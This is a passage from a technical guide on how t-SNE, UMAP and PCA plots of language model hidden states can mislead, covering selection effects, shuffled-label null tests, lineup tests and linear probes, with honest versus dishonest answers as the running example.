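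### When real clusters appear and when they stay hidden

If the hidden states form sufficiently well-separated clusters, t-SNE will show them. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, prove this under two conditions. First, each cluster must be roughly spherical, meaning that for some number $b$, no two of its points have a squared distance much below $b$, and every point is within a squared distance $b$ of at least 51% of the cluster. Second, squared distances between points in different clusters must be at least $1+\gamma\log n$ times the larger of the two clusters' $b$ values, where $n$ is the number of points and $\gamma$ measures how loosely the first condition holds. With high probability, each point in the plot is then at least twice as far from every other cluster as from any point in its own.

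An earlier proof by Linderman and Steinerberger showed that points in the same cluster move towards each other. Arora and colleagues point out that this left open whether all the clusters might collapse into one. The newer proof rules this out by tracking the centres of the clusters, but it covers a version of t-SNE that keeps the exaggeration on throughout.

The theorem can apply even when the clusters' centres are much closer together than the clusters are wide. For round normal distributions in $d$ dimensions, it requires a distance between centres on the order of $d^{1/4}$, while each cloud has a radius of about $d^{1/2}$. In 4,096 dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms, the distance is 8 and the radius is 64. Arora and colleagues show a mixture of ten such clouds that PCA merges into one and t-SNE separates. The engineers could therefore see mixed colours in a PCA plot and two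 clear clusters in a t-SNE plot of the same hidden states.

However, clusters in a t-SNE plot don't imply that a direction in the original space separates the groups. Arora and colleagues also consider two normal distributions with the same centre, one at least 1.5 times as wide as the other, and prove that t-SNE makes the narrower one visible as a cluster. Both groups have the same average along every direction, so a linear probe would have an AUC of 0.5 on held-out data. If honest answers differed from dishonest ones only in being more uniform, a t-SNE plot might show them as a cluster even though there was no "honesty direction" in the hidden states.

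Outside the conditions of the theorem, t-SNE can miss real clusters. Yang and colleagues give five real data sets as examples, ranging from 58,000 sensor readings of a space shuttle to 11 million simulated particle collisions. In each, the matrix of affinities had a clear block for every cluster, so the cluster information was available before t-SNE began placing points. But after 10,000 steps, ten times the default, the plots showed a diamond full of small fragments, a ball or a hairball instead of the clusters.

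For the three smallest sets, the team tried perplexities from 10 to 150 and two better optimisers. The optimisers mostly reached a lower t-SNE loss but did not reveal the clusters. A different method did reveal them, though its layouts had a higher t-SNE loss. The failure therefore comes from t-SNE's objective, and more computing time would not have fixed it.

Yang and colleagues also checked Arora's two conditions on seven data sets with known clusters, including two standard benchmarks. None met the separation condition for any value of $\gamma$ they tried. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a plot can still succeed when the data don't meet them, but a researcher can seldom cite the theorem as a reason to trust a particular figure.

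Expected clusters can be missing from a plot because of the neighbour graph or because of the placement. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) propose a check of the graph that needs no plot. For each point, precision is the share of its link weight that goes to points with the same label, and recall is the share of all points with that label to which it is linked. If precision is low, no placement can separate the labels. If both are high and the plot still mixes the labels, the problem is in the placement.

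### Very different data can give the same plot

A plot can also show sharp clusters when the separation in the original space is slight. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, trace this to the first formula. Adding a constant $c$ to every squared distance multiplies every term in the numerator and denominator by the same factor, $e^{-c/2\sigma_i^2}$, which cancels. This leaves the affinities unchanged at every width, so the perplexity search selects the same width and t-SNE has the same problem to solve.

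The silhouette score does change. For each point, it takes the average distance $a$ to its own group and $b$ to the nearest other group, and computes $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. Suppose all squared distances are 1 within groups and 4 between them, and then add 100 to each:

| | Original data | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a group | 1 | 101 |
| Squared distance between groups | 4 | 104 |
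| Distance within a group | 1 | 10.05 |
| Distance between groups | 2 | 10.20 |
| Silhouette score | 0.5 | 0.015 |
| t-SNE plot | Two clusters | The same two clusters |

Bergam and colleagues prove that for any data set with clusters, and any fraction, however small, there is another data set with that fraction of the original's silhouette score and the same possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity. They built such a data set to match a well-known one of 2,638 blood cells, and its plot was practically indistinguishable from the original's. Researchers often run PCA before t-SNE. This breaks the exact equivalence, but in the team's tests, data sets with very different silhouette scores still produced similar plots.

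Nearly identical data can also give very different plots. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all the same distance apart and changed the squared distances by no more than about 1%. t-SNE drew strikingly different plots depending on the changes. The researchers designed the changes to produce those plots, so the result doesn't mean that random noise would usually look like two neat groups. But many high-dimensional data sets have nearly equal distances, and small differences between those distances can have a large effect on the plot. A stable plot doesn't prove that the structure is real, either. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports data sets on which repeated runs agree closely while fitting noise.

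Adding a single point can remove the clusters from a t-SNE plot. In one experiment, t-SNE showed two clusters for 400 points drawn from two normal distributions in 2,000 dimensions. When one point was added at the mean of all the others, the clusters vanished, while a PCA plot hardly changed. If every coordinate has a variance of 1, the squared distance between two points in such a cloud is about 4,000, but the squared distance from each point to the centre is only about 2,000. The new point therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of almost all the others and takes up much of the affinity that t-SNE assigns to their neighbours. An ordinary prompt's hidden state is unlikely to fall at the mean, but a researcher who adds the mean hidden state to the data to mark it on the plot would put a point exactly there.

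t-SNE also hides outliers. Bergam and colleagues measure how far a point stands apart by dividing its distance from the other points by the diameter of those points. In a t-SNE plot of n points, when n is large, this ratio can't exceed about 3.27 for any data, and in practice it seldom passed 0.2. Even a remote point has a total affinity of at least $1/(2n)$ to the others, so the algorithm has to place it near something. In a sample of 5,050 financial records with 50 frauds, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the ordinary customers, while PCA kept most of them apart. t-SNE could likewise place the extreme first-token state that dominates a PCA plot inside a cluster, where it would be hard to notice.

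The team also tested both effects on language model vectors for 2,225 BBC News articles on five topics. Adding 220 points chosen to attract their neighbours could halve the silhouette score of the articles in the t-SNE plot. Adding 1,100 distant outliers, about half the number of articles, did no damage.

Much of this also held for UMAP. It produced similar plots for the real blood cells and their impostor, but put the clusters in different places. It was just as unstable when all distances were nearly equal. A single point at the mean affected it less, although several such points could change the shapes of the clusters considerably. The formulas suggest that UMAP came so close to the t-SNE result because it depends mostly on which points are neighbours, and adding a constant to all squared distances leaves the order of neighbours unchanged.

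### Why ignoring a constant can be useful

Insensitivity to a constant can also help, because noise spread over many dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge this with an example in which they sampled two clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, the distances became more alike, but the t-SNE plot stayed the same and correctly showed two clusters.

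In the table's example, suppose each of the engineers' 200 hidden states gets a new dimension of its own and moves along it by $\sqrt{50}$. Any two states then differ by $\sqrt{50}$ in each of two new dimensions, so every squared distance grows by 50 + 50 = 100 and the silhouette score falls to 0.015. The original coordinates haven't changed, so a direction that separated the two groups perfectly before still does, with the same margin. So the groups can be perfectly linearly separable even when the silhouette score in the full space is weak, and the t-SNE plot comes closer to what a probe would find.

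Real noise adds only a roughly constant amount to squared distances. If independent noise in 4,096 dimensions adds 100 on average, the amount varies by about 2.2 from pair to pair, while the groups differ by 3. Even so, roughly nine in ten of a state's 35 nearest neighbours would come from its own group, which is enough for t-SNE to separate the groups.

A t-SNE or UMAP plot can't show how much noise the algorithm ignored. The plots from before and after training can be identical even if the silhouette score fell from 0.5 to 0.015, or rose from 0.015 to 0.5. Neither the plots nor the silhouette score shows whether training changed how well a probe could separate the groups.

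### Why two dimensions are not enough

Three points in a plane can all be the same distance apart, as the corners of an equilateral triangle. A fourth equidistant point needs a third dimension, and in general $n$ equidistant points need $n-1$ dimensions. Any 2D plot of 200 nearly equidistant hidden states must therefore show some pairs as closer than others, even though the distances between the hidden states are almost equal.

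*Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) examines how many dimensions a plot needs just to keep neighbours close and all other points further away. It treats the data as a graph that links each point to its neighbours, and requires linked points to lie within some distance $r$ of each other and all other pairs to be at least $\alpha r$ apart. For the overwhelming majority of graphs on $n$ points, the number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to $\log n$. Limiting every point to the same small number of neighbours barely helps, and graphs with distinct clusters typically have the same problem.

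These results describe how the required number of dimensions grows with the number of points, and they set only weak limits for small data sets. With $\alpha=1$ and the constants in the theorem, the bound rules out a plane only from about a million points. Snoeck and colleagues cite an older result that is stricter for ordinary space. For almost all graphs with $n \geq 37$ points, placing linked points less than a distance of 1 apart and all others further apart requires at least $n/15$ dimensions. For 200 points, that means at least 14 dimensions.

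However, hidden states don't form a typical random graph, and some graphs are easy to draw. For example, if all the points within each group are neighbours and no links connect the groups, the whole graph fits on a line. A plot can therefore show correctly which points belong together even when much of the arrangement inside each cluster is arbitrary. Measurements on real data show a similar pattern, and they are central to a dispute among biologists.

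### Chari and Pachter against the defenders

Single-cell genomics measures the activity of thousands of genes in each cell, and papers in the field often include a t-SNE or UMAP plot of the cells. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argue that such plots distort the data so much that they are counterproductive even for exploration.

They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the plot with its 30 nearest in the full space. The average Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common, was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, two sets of 30 share about 14 members. They also found groups of cells that were all equally close to one another and groups that were all equally far apart. UMAP scattered both kinds of group in the same way.

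One of their tests resembles the comparisons in alignment papers. They used two methods to merge data sets from different laboratories. In the full space, both methods mixed the cells about equally well, but the UMAP plots showed good mixing for one and poor mixing for the other. A reader of the plots would have concluded that one method was much better. Plots from before and after fine-tuning could mislead readers in the same way.

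For their best-known argument, Chari and Pachter trained a network to arrange cells in the outline of an elephant while preserving distances as well as it could. The resulting plot preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within them about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these numbers but rejected the conclusion. Both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve. Lause and colleagues therefore measured recall, the share of a cell's ten nearest neighbours that remained its neighbours in the plot. Recall was above 15% for t-SNE and UMAP and below 5% for PCA and the elephant. Their predictions of a cell's type from its neighbours in the plot were right more than 90% of the time with t-SNE and UMAP, and less than 62% with PCA and the elephant.

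Recall stayed below 40% for every method in the defenders' own results, so most of the exact neighbours are lost. Their replacements are mostly nearby cells of the same type. The type labels came from clustering, which could favour methods that draw clusters, but Lause and colleagues got the same result with simulated cells whose true types they knew. This problem is usually smaller in alignment plots, since the labels come from the prompts or the replies.

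They also found that the silhouette score was much higher in the t-SNE and UMAP plots than in the full space. They take this as a sign that distances in the full space are unreliable because it has so many dimensions, which fits the argument about noise. The difference also means that a silhouette score computed from plot coordinates doesn't measure how separate the hidden states are, even though it looks more objective than the plot.

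Critics and defenders of the plots agree that they distort distances and that nobody should run further calculations on the coordinates. They disagree about whether the plots are good for finding ideas to test. The defenders have the better case here, because an arrangement that predicts a cell's type nine times out of ten is less arbitrary than one shaped like an elephant. The critics are right about anything that depends on distance. De Bodt and colleagues, who include one of the defenders, advise in their review against using a two-dimensional plot to support definitive scientific statements.

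They also recommend publishing a measure of quality with any plot that is important to an argument. Two simple measures are recall and the correlation between distances in the full space and in the plot. Across the four data sets in their review, t-SNE did best on recall, while PCA and another method that aims to preserve distances did best on the correlation. Recall should be compared with the level expected by chance. If 200 points were placed at random, about 5% of each point's ten nearest neighbours would be correct, and with 10,000 points only 0.1% would be.

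### What size, gaps, distances and shapes can support

Suppose the engineers' t-SNE plot shows two islands, one for each colour. This is good evidence that the two kinds of prompt differ in the hidden states, because t-SNE never used the labels. t-SNE can create islands itself. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) describes small, spurious clusters that form in arbitrary places even when the data have none. But those islands would contain both colours, and a perfect match, like a clean split in a PCA plot, would practically never occur by luck. The evidence therefore comes from how well the colours match the islands, and the white space between them adds little. This reasoning assumes that the engineers planned a single plot and that the prompts are independent. Ten rewordings of one question, for example, would form an island of one colour whatever the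 model represents.

t-SNE and UMAP can show a gap between two clusters even when intermediate cases exist. De Bodt and colleagues note that in a plot of human genomes, a person with parents from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two. A manual page that half answers the question could also appear inside one cluster. This kind of exaggeration can have consequences outside the laboratory. For example, a study of a million American volunteers drew criticism for a UMAP plot of genomes coloured by self-reported race. Two groups can also differ without a visible gap, as Yang's examples show, and if the researchers ran PCA first, it may already have removed a concept with low variance.

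Readers can learn very little from the distance between clusters. In t-SNE, two clusters that lie five bell-curve widths apart have affinities of around a millionth of the maximum, and at fifty widths the affinities are practically zero, so t-SNE has almost no information with which to distinguish the two cases. In UMAP, clusters without links don't attract each other, and their positions depend on the starting layout and the random repulsion. Even so, *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that published papers commonly interpret such distances. If the engineers' islands lie twice as far apart after fine-tuning, the engineers can't conclude that the model separates the two kinds of page more strongly.

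Cluster size is also a poor measure of variety. If all distances inside an isolated cluster grew tenfold, t-SNE would use bell curves ten times as wide, and the affinities would stay the same. UMAP's widths adjust in a similar way. A cluster's area tends to reflect how many points it has, so a small, dense cluster of honest answers doesn't show that honest answers are more alike than dishonest ones.

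The shapes in t-SNE and UMAP plots can be misleading. UMAP turned a ring with a visible width into a thin loop, and it drew one type of worm cell almost as a line, although PCA showed that the cells varied in two dimensions. De Bodt and colleagues report that t-SNE and UMAP broke a continuous process into separate clusters in data from developing brain tissue. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists the opposite error, a path that isn't in the data, as a known artefact. A chain of dots from "dishonest" to "honest" is therefore not evidence of a scale of honesty in the model. An odd shape is still worth investigating, because it may reveal a mistake in the data. De Bodt and colleagues mention long, thin clusters that appeared because someone had left the sample numbers in as a feature.

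## How choices of layer, data and settings can produce a clear picture

The case for treating two clearly separated clusters as good evidence has so far assumed that the engineers planned one plot and published it. If they looked at hundreds of plots and published the clearest, readers need to know how clear the best of hundreds would look if there were no real difference between the groups. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn that visual inspection invites cherry-picking, intended or not, and that researchers can see what they already believe in a plot, as in an inkblot test.

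### Counting the plots behind one figure

Suppose the engineers' model has 32 layers. They could record the hidden state at the end of the manual page, at the end of the question or at the last token of the prompt. They could use t-SNE or UMAP, each with five settings for the number of neighbours. That makes

$$32\times 3\times 2\times 5=960$$

candidate plots. The choice of whether to standardise doubles the number to 1,920, and three random seeds bring it to 5,760.

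Suppose a viewer would call 1% of such plots separated even if the labels meant nothing. About 10 of the 960 would then look separated by chance. If the plots were independent, the probability that none did would be $0.99^{960}$, or about 0.00006.

The plots are far from independent. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so the states at layers 20 and 21 are similar, and every plot uses the same prompts and labels. Dependence leaves the expected number of false alarms at about 10 but makes them more likely to occur together. In an extreme case, the 960 plots might consist of 20 groups of 48 near-identical pictures. The chance that at least one group looks separated is then only 18%, but if one does, all 48 of its plots look separated. A pattern that appears in a dozen neighbouring layers may therefore be hardly better evidence than the same pattern in one.

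Luck is a serious explanation for separated groups in a plot of 20 prompts, but a poor one for a clean split of 200. Suppose a researcher looks at 1,920 independent axes, two per plot, all chosen without using the labels. With 100 prompts of each kind, the largest chance gap between the group means would be about half a standard deviation, and a line halfway between the groups would leave about 40% of the dots on the wrong side. With ten prompts of each kind, the largest gap would be about 1.4 standard deviations and only about one dot in six would be on the wrong side, which would make a persuasive figure.

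Choosing which layer to show can mislead even when the pattern in the plot isn't due to chance, especially about what fine-tuning changed. A PCA plot shows only the top two components, so a small shift in the variances during fine-tuning could make support from the manual page visible at four layers and hide it at four others. Fine-tuning would then seem to have created a representation of grounding if the engineers print one of the first four layers, and to have destroyed it if they print one of the others.

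Choices about data have similar effects. The engineers might notice ten dots in the wrong cloud, reread the pages behind them and exclude them as too ambiguous. Even if they are right about all ten, the new plot will exaggerate the separation unless they check the other 190 pages just as strictly.

### An axis chosen with the labels

Some papers subtract the mean hidden state of one group from the mean of the other, call the result the honesty direction, and use it as the horizontal axis instead of PCA, t-SNE or UMAP. If they plot the same states they used to compute the means, the two groups will look separated even if the states are pure noise.

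Suppose two groups each have $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, and every coordinate of every point is independent noise with variance 1. Each group's mean has variance $1/n$ in each coordinate, so the difference between the two means, $m$, has variance $2/n$ in each coordinate. Summing over all $d$ coordinates gives $m$ an expected squared length of $2d/n$. When $d$ is large, the actual squared length stays close to this value.

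The axis is $m$ divided by its length, and the gap between the groups along this axis is

$$\frac{m^{\top}m}{\|m\|}=\|m\|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}}$$

Within each group, the points still have a standard deviation of about 1 along the axis. With 4,096 dimensions and 300 points per group, the gap is $\sqrt{8192/300}$, or about 5.2 standard deviations, so only about three of the 600 points would fall on the wrong side of the midpoint. If the researchers drew 600 new points from the same noise and plotted them along the same axis, the expected gap would be zero, because the new points had no influence on the axis. With the engineers' 100 prompts of each kind, the false gap would be about 9 standard deviations.

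In *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2013) drew two samples of 50 points from the same normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions. They fitted a linear classifier to tell the samples apart and plotted the points along the direction it found. The samples looked very well separated. But when they shuffled the labels and fitted the classifier again, the separation was just as good, so the first plot was not evidence of a real difference.

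Real hidden states give a smaller false gap when the axis is the difference of means, because their variance is uneven. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ are the variances along the principal components, the expected squared length of $m$ becomes $2\sum\lambda_i/n$. But $m$ tends to point along high-variance directions, where the points within each group are also widely spread. Their variance along the axis is roughly $\sum\lambda_i^2/\sum\lambda_i$. Dividing the gap by the corresponding standard deviation gives

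$$\sqrt{\frac{2d_{\text{eff}}}{n}},\qquad d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum\lambda_i^2}$$

The effective number of dimensions, $d_{\text{eff}}$, equals $d$ if all the variances are equal and is smaller otherwise. If $d_{\text{eff}}$ is 100, the false gap with 300 points per group falls from 5.2 to 0.8 standard deviations. But a classifier that can use low-variance directions can usually still separate the points perfectly.

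PCA avoids this fault because it never uses the labels. Shuffling them leaves every dot where it was, so meaningless labels can't affect the axes. With 300 points per group, chance typically separates the group means along a component by $\sqrt{2/300}$, or about 0.08 standard deviations. Researchers lose this protection if they use the labels to choose which components to plot. If they look at the ten largest components and print the pair that best separates the colours, they have chosen from 45 plots.

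An axis chosen using labels can be informative, but it needs to be tested on new points or compared with axes chosen using shuffled labels. Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, made this comparison using the activity of 3,571 genes in 72 leukaemia patients. They searched for the two-dimensional view that best separated three types of the disease, then repeated the search 19 times with shuffled labels. Most of the shuffled views also showed separate groups. The real view showed the clearest separation, which was some evidence of a real difference, but much less than the picture suggested on its own. Roy Chowdhury, Cook and colleagues (2015), in *Using visual statistical inference to better understand random class separations*, later studied this problem, which arises when there are many variables and few cases.

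### The dead salmon argument

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places separately without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on the inner workings of models has the same weakness and some deeper ones.

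The paper's equivalent of the salmon is BERT, an early language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged the hidden states over each sentence and computed principal components at each layer. They then marked every combination of layer and component whose correlation with the reviews' sentiment had a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a correlation at least that strong would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no relationship. Some combinations met this threshold even though the model had learned nothing.

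Running many tests can be expected to produce some significant correlations by chance. With 12 layers and ten components each, for example, there are 120 tests, and about six will pass a threshold of 0.05 by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here would lower it to about 0.0004. The researchers deliberately left out any such correction to show what a careless analysis returns, and they don't expect the correlations to remain significant with one.

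A linear probe on the random model also predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance. This is probably because random weights still give words like "wonderful" and "dreadful" different vectors, so the average over a sentence contains some information about which words are in it. Correcting for the number of tests doesn't help with this, because the information is really there, even though the model didn't learn it.

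The paper therefore proposes comparing the trained model with randomised copies of itself, and tries this on three probing tasks with 100 copies each:

| Task | Randomised copies | Trained model compared with the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | All weights random | No layer significantly better, though every layer beat guessing by a wide margin |
| Parts of speech, BERT | All weights random | Only the middle layers significantly better |
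| Latitude and longitude of places, Pythia-160m | Layers random, token vectors unchanged | The final layers significantly better |

In the third task, a probe on the token vectors, before any layer had processed them, explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly. A plot of place names coloured by continent might therefore look orderly without showing anything the layers computed.

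For the test itself, researchers count how many of the $B$ randomised copies score at least as well as the trained model. If the count is $b$, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. A non-significant result doesn't mean the trained model lacks the information. In the sentiment task, the later layers had a growing advantage over the copies.

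*The Dead Salmons* also lists shuffled labels, partly trained checkpoints, models with only some layers randomised and random rotations of the hidden states. Researchers have to pick the comparison that matches their claim. Rotations are no use for testing a plot because they preserve every distance. They leave a PCA plot unchanged except for possible mirror images, and they don't alter the neighbours that t-SNE and UMAP depend on. A random model is also a weak test of the engineers' claim that fine-tuning on manuals taught the model about grounding. The best comparison is the same starting model fine-tuned on something else, like the controls that Zolfaghari trained on data unrelated to honesty.

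The paper calls these comparisons a low bar, because several incompatible explanations of a network can pass them. It also exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, not test them.

### Exploring and confirming

Exploratory analysis looks for patterns that nobody predicted, while confirmatory analysis tests a prediction made beforehand. In their 2025 review, de Bodt and colleagues classify two-dimensional plots as exploratory. They compare the plots to microscopes and telescopes, which show things that researchers had not thought to look for.

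The review defends three uses of plots. They can suggest hypotheses, as when some of its contributors found that retracted papers clustered in a map of abstracts. They can expose problems, such as wrong labels, duplicated samples or differences between batches of data. They can also help communication, because far more readers will study a picture of a data set than download it, and they may notice something the researchers missed. Buja and colleagues warn against relying on formal tests alone, because each test checks only for something an analyst thought to look for, and an analyst who never looks at the data may miss an obvious structure.

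To address selection, the review recommends that researchers try more than one method and vary settings that have a clear meaning, such as the number of neighbours, while mostly leaving technical settings at their defaults. It also recommends that they publish additional plots in a supplement, report the range of settings they tried, disclose when a plot prompted a later analysis, and test any hypothesis independently of the plot that suggested it.

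Another recommendation is to colour the same plot by everything known about the samples. If the engineers recolour their two clouds by chapter and find that one consists of troubleshooting pages and the other of warranty terms, they have found the confound. How the plot is drawn also matters. Dots drawn last can hide the ones underneath, so de Bodt and colleagues suggest drawing them in random order. Stretching a plot in one direction exaggerates the gaps in that direction.

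*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* examined 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. The most common approach was to use a dimensionality-reduction plot as an improvised statistical test, with visible separation as the evidence. In one physics paper, researchers measured honey with an "electronic tongue" and treated separate clusters in a PCA plot as confirmation that the device could identify which flowers the honey came from. Other researchers explored the data first and tested afterwards. Some, especially in biology, first checked that known groups separated in the plot and then used the same plot to look for new patterns.

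In one chemistry paper in the survey, researchers wanted to distinguish three species of turmeric. PCA did not separate them clearly, and the paper omitted that plot. The researchers then used a method that relies on the species labels to choose its axes, and reported that it told the species apart. The species may well differ chemically, but switching from a method that ignores labels to one that uses them tends to produce separation whether or not they do.

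The survey also found that papers usually named their software but often didn't mention optional settings such as perplexity. Most of them probably used the defaults, but when a paper doesn't report its settings, readers can't rule out that someone tried many and kept the one that suited the hypothesis.

The survey also criticizes statistical tests on PCA coordinates because they use the same data twice. This seems too broad. If the groups are clusters that someone spotted in the plot, testing whether they differ is circular. But if the labels come from outside the plot and the researchers chose the component in advance, PCA has not used the labels, and a test with shuffled labels is sound. The survey is small and leaves out computer science, so it can't show how common any of these habits are in alignment research.

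### How stable the pictures are

If small changes to the data rearrange a plot, its details are probably not worth interpreting. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) tested nine projection methods, including PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, for this sensitivity. They repeatedly drew random subsets of the data or added a little noise, projected the result, and checked whether a clustering algorithm found the same groups in the projection and whether each point kept the same neighbours.

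The neighbours were fairly unstable for most methods and data sets, and no method was the most stable on every data set. Different methods also agreed only moderately on the groups. Most pairs scored around 0.5, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement. t-SNE agreed more closely with PCA and UMAP, scoring over 0.7. All the data were tables of measurements or counts, so these figures may not apply to hidden states.

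Stable results were not always accurate either. In a breast cancer dataset, none of the methods recovered the known tumour types, but the groups they found were moderately stable. When runs differ, *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* argues that researchers should show readers the variation, because a single tidy plot encourages confirmation bias and hides how many patterns an analyst could have picked.

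Changing the random seed is also a weak test. It changes the algorithm's starting layout or random steps but not the prompts, and standard PCA has no seed to change. A new sample of prompts is a stronger test because it shows whether the pattern depends on the 200 that the engineers happened to write. The distinction matters most for t-SNE, which Bergam and colleagues proved can turn tiny differences in distance into very different plots.

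### Procedures that limit selection

The remedies help test different claims, but none tests whether the model uses the structure seen in the projection, because that requires changing the hidden states and observing what the model does.

| Remedy | Claims it protects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the choices in advance | Difference, change | An unrepresentative choice of layer or prompts |
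| Show all layers, several seeds and new samples of prompts | Difference, change, and generality to prompts of the same kind | A confound that all the prompts share |
| Shuffle the labels | Difference | Labels that stand for something other than the named concept |
| Compare with randomised or differently trained models | Change, and part of content | A confound that the model learned in training |
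| Recolour by length, layout and source | Content | A confound that nobody recorded |
| Hide the real plot among null plots | Difference | The same as shuffling |

Engineers can fix their choices by writing down the layer, the token, the projection and its settings, the rules for excluding prompts, and what would count as separation before they make any plot. They should use the same choices for the model before and after fine-tuning. If they don't know which layer to use, they can explore freely with half the prompts and then make a single plot of the other half. Rewordings of the same question must stay in the same half, because otherwise the second half would include questions they had already explored.

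Showing every layer takes 32 small panels per model, which fit in an appendix. Readers can then see whether the separation appears at one layer or many, and whether fine-tuning created it or moved it from one layer to another. Repeating the projection with three seeds and on a few random subsets of the prompts shows how much of the layout is stable.

Shuffling can correct for the whole search, even if the engineers have already looked at all 960 plots:

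1. Choose a measure of separation, such as the average share of a dot's ten nearest neighbours that have its colour.
2. Compute it for all 960 plots and keep the highest value.
3. Shuffle the labels among the prompts, recolour all 960 plots accordingly and again keep the highest value.
4. Repeat the third step 99 times.
5. Count the shuffles whose highest value is at least as large as the real one, add 1 and divide by 100. The result is the p-value.

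This test compares the best of 960 real plots with the best of 960 plots whose labels have been shuffled. It also accounts for the dependence between plots, since shuffling leaves their similarities intact. It takes little compute because the dots stay in place and only their colours change. If the labels helped to choose an axis, the engineers must recompute it after every shuffle, as Wei and colleagues do.

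The shuffle has to keep related data points together. In one example, Buja and colleagues compared the wages of three groups of workers, with up to 13 measurements per person, and shuffled the group labels between people. If the engineers had written ten versions of each question, they would similarly have to shuffle whole questions. Otherwise, the null plots would break up the tight islands that the ten versions form, and the real plot would stand out for that reason alone.

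A low p-value from the test is evidence that the two groups have different distributions, but they may differ in spread rather than on average. Wei and colleagues show that whether the test detects a difference in spread depends on the measure it uses. A low p-value after fine-tuning isn't evidence of change, because the groups may have differed just as much before.

### The lineup test

A numerical measure detects only the kind of separation it was designed for. Buja and colleagues propose a visual test modelled on a police lineup. The analyst makes 19 null plots, for example by shuffling the labels, and places the real plot at random among them. A viewer who has not seen the real plot then picks the one that looks most different. If the labels are unrelated to the hidden states, the chance of picking the real plot is 1 in 20, so a correct choice has a p-value of 0.05. The viewer doesn't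 have to say in advance what to look for or explain the choice afterwards.

The engineers could show such a set to colleagues from another department. If they chose the real plot as the clearest of 960, a fair comparison requires each null plot to be the clearest of 960 under its own shuffle. More viewers make the test more sensitive. If three out of five independent viewers pick the real plot, the p-value is about 0.001. This assumes the null plots are equally eye-catching, which they seldom are. Graphics Group @ ISU (2020) describes a refinement for null plots that differ in visual interest. Wickham's *Tools for Graphical Inference* provides free software for generating null data and lineups.

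Analysts can test themselves only once, because afterwards they are likely to recognise the real plot by its quirks. The instructions given to viewers also matter. In the wages example, the curves in some null plots diverged at the edges more strikingly than those in the real plot, so Buja and colleagues told viewers to concentrate on the middle, where there were more data. Without that hint, a viewer might have picked the wrong plot even though the real one contained an unusual feature.

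They also suggest a training exercise, named after the Rorschach inkblot test, in which an analyst looks through a series of null plots and reports every pattern that seems real. All of the reported patterns are false discoveries, so their number measures how readily the analyst sees structure in noise. To keep the analyst alert, an assistant can tell them that the real plot may or may not be in the series.

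## Testing separation on held-out data with linear probes

A lineup can show that the two clouds are unlikely to be due to chance, but not how often the engineers could tell from the hidden states whether a new page answers the question. A linear probe can estimate this, and it uses every number in the hidden state instead of just the two coordinates on the plot.

### Two ways to find a direction

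A linear probe gives each hidden state $x$ a score, $w^{\top}x+b$, where $w$ holds one weight per coordinate and $b$ is a constant. The two common types of probe use different methods to compute $w$.

Logistic regression converts the score into a probability:

$$P(y=1\mid x)=\sigma(w^{\top}x+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

It then looks for weights that make the correct labels probable. With the labels written as +1 and −1, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, minimise

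$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w^{\top}x_i+b)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

The first term is large when states fall on the wrong side of the boundary, and the second penalises large weights. Without the second term, the weights would grow indefinitely whenever some direction separates the fitting data perfectly, which almost always happens in thousands of dimensions.

The other common probe is the difference of means, already familiar as an axis for plots:

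$$w=\bar{x}_{1}-\bar{x}_{0}$$

Taking the difference of means requires no optimisation, but it ignores how coordinates vary together. Suppose the first coordinate is the sum of a label (+1 for honest answers, −1 for dishonest ones) and a topic value with a standard deviation of 3, and the second coordinate is the topic value alone. The difference of means uses only the first coordinate and reaches an AUC of about 0.68. Logistic regression can subtract the second coordinate from the first, which cancels the topic and separates the groups perfectly. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) makes a similar correction by multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix.

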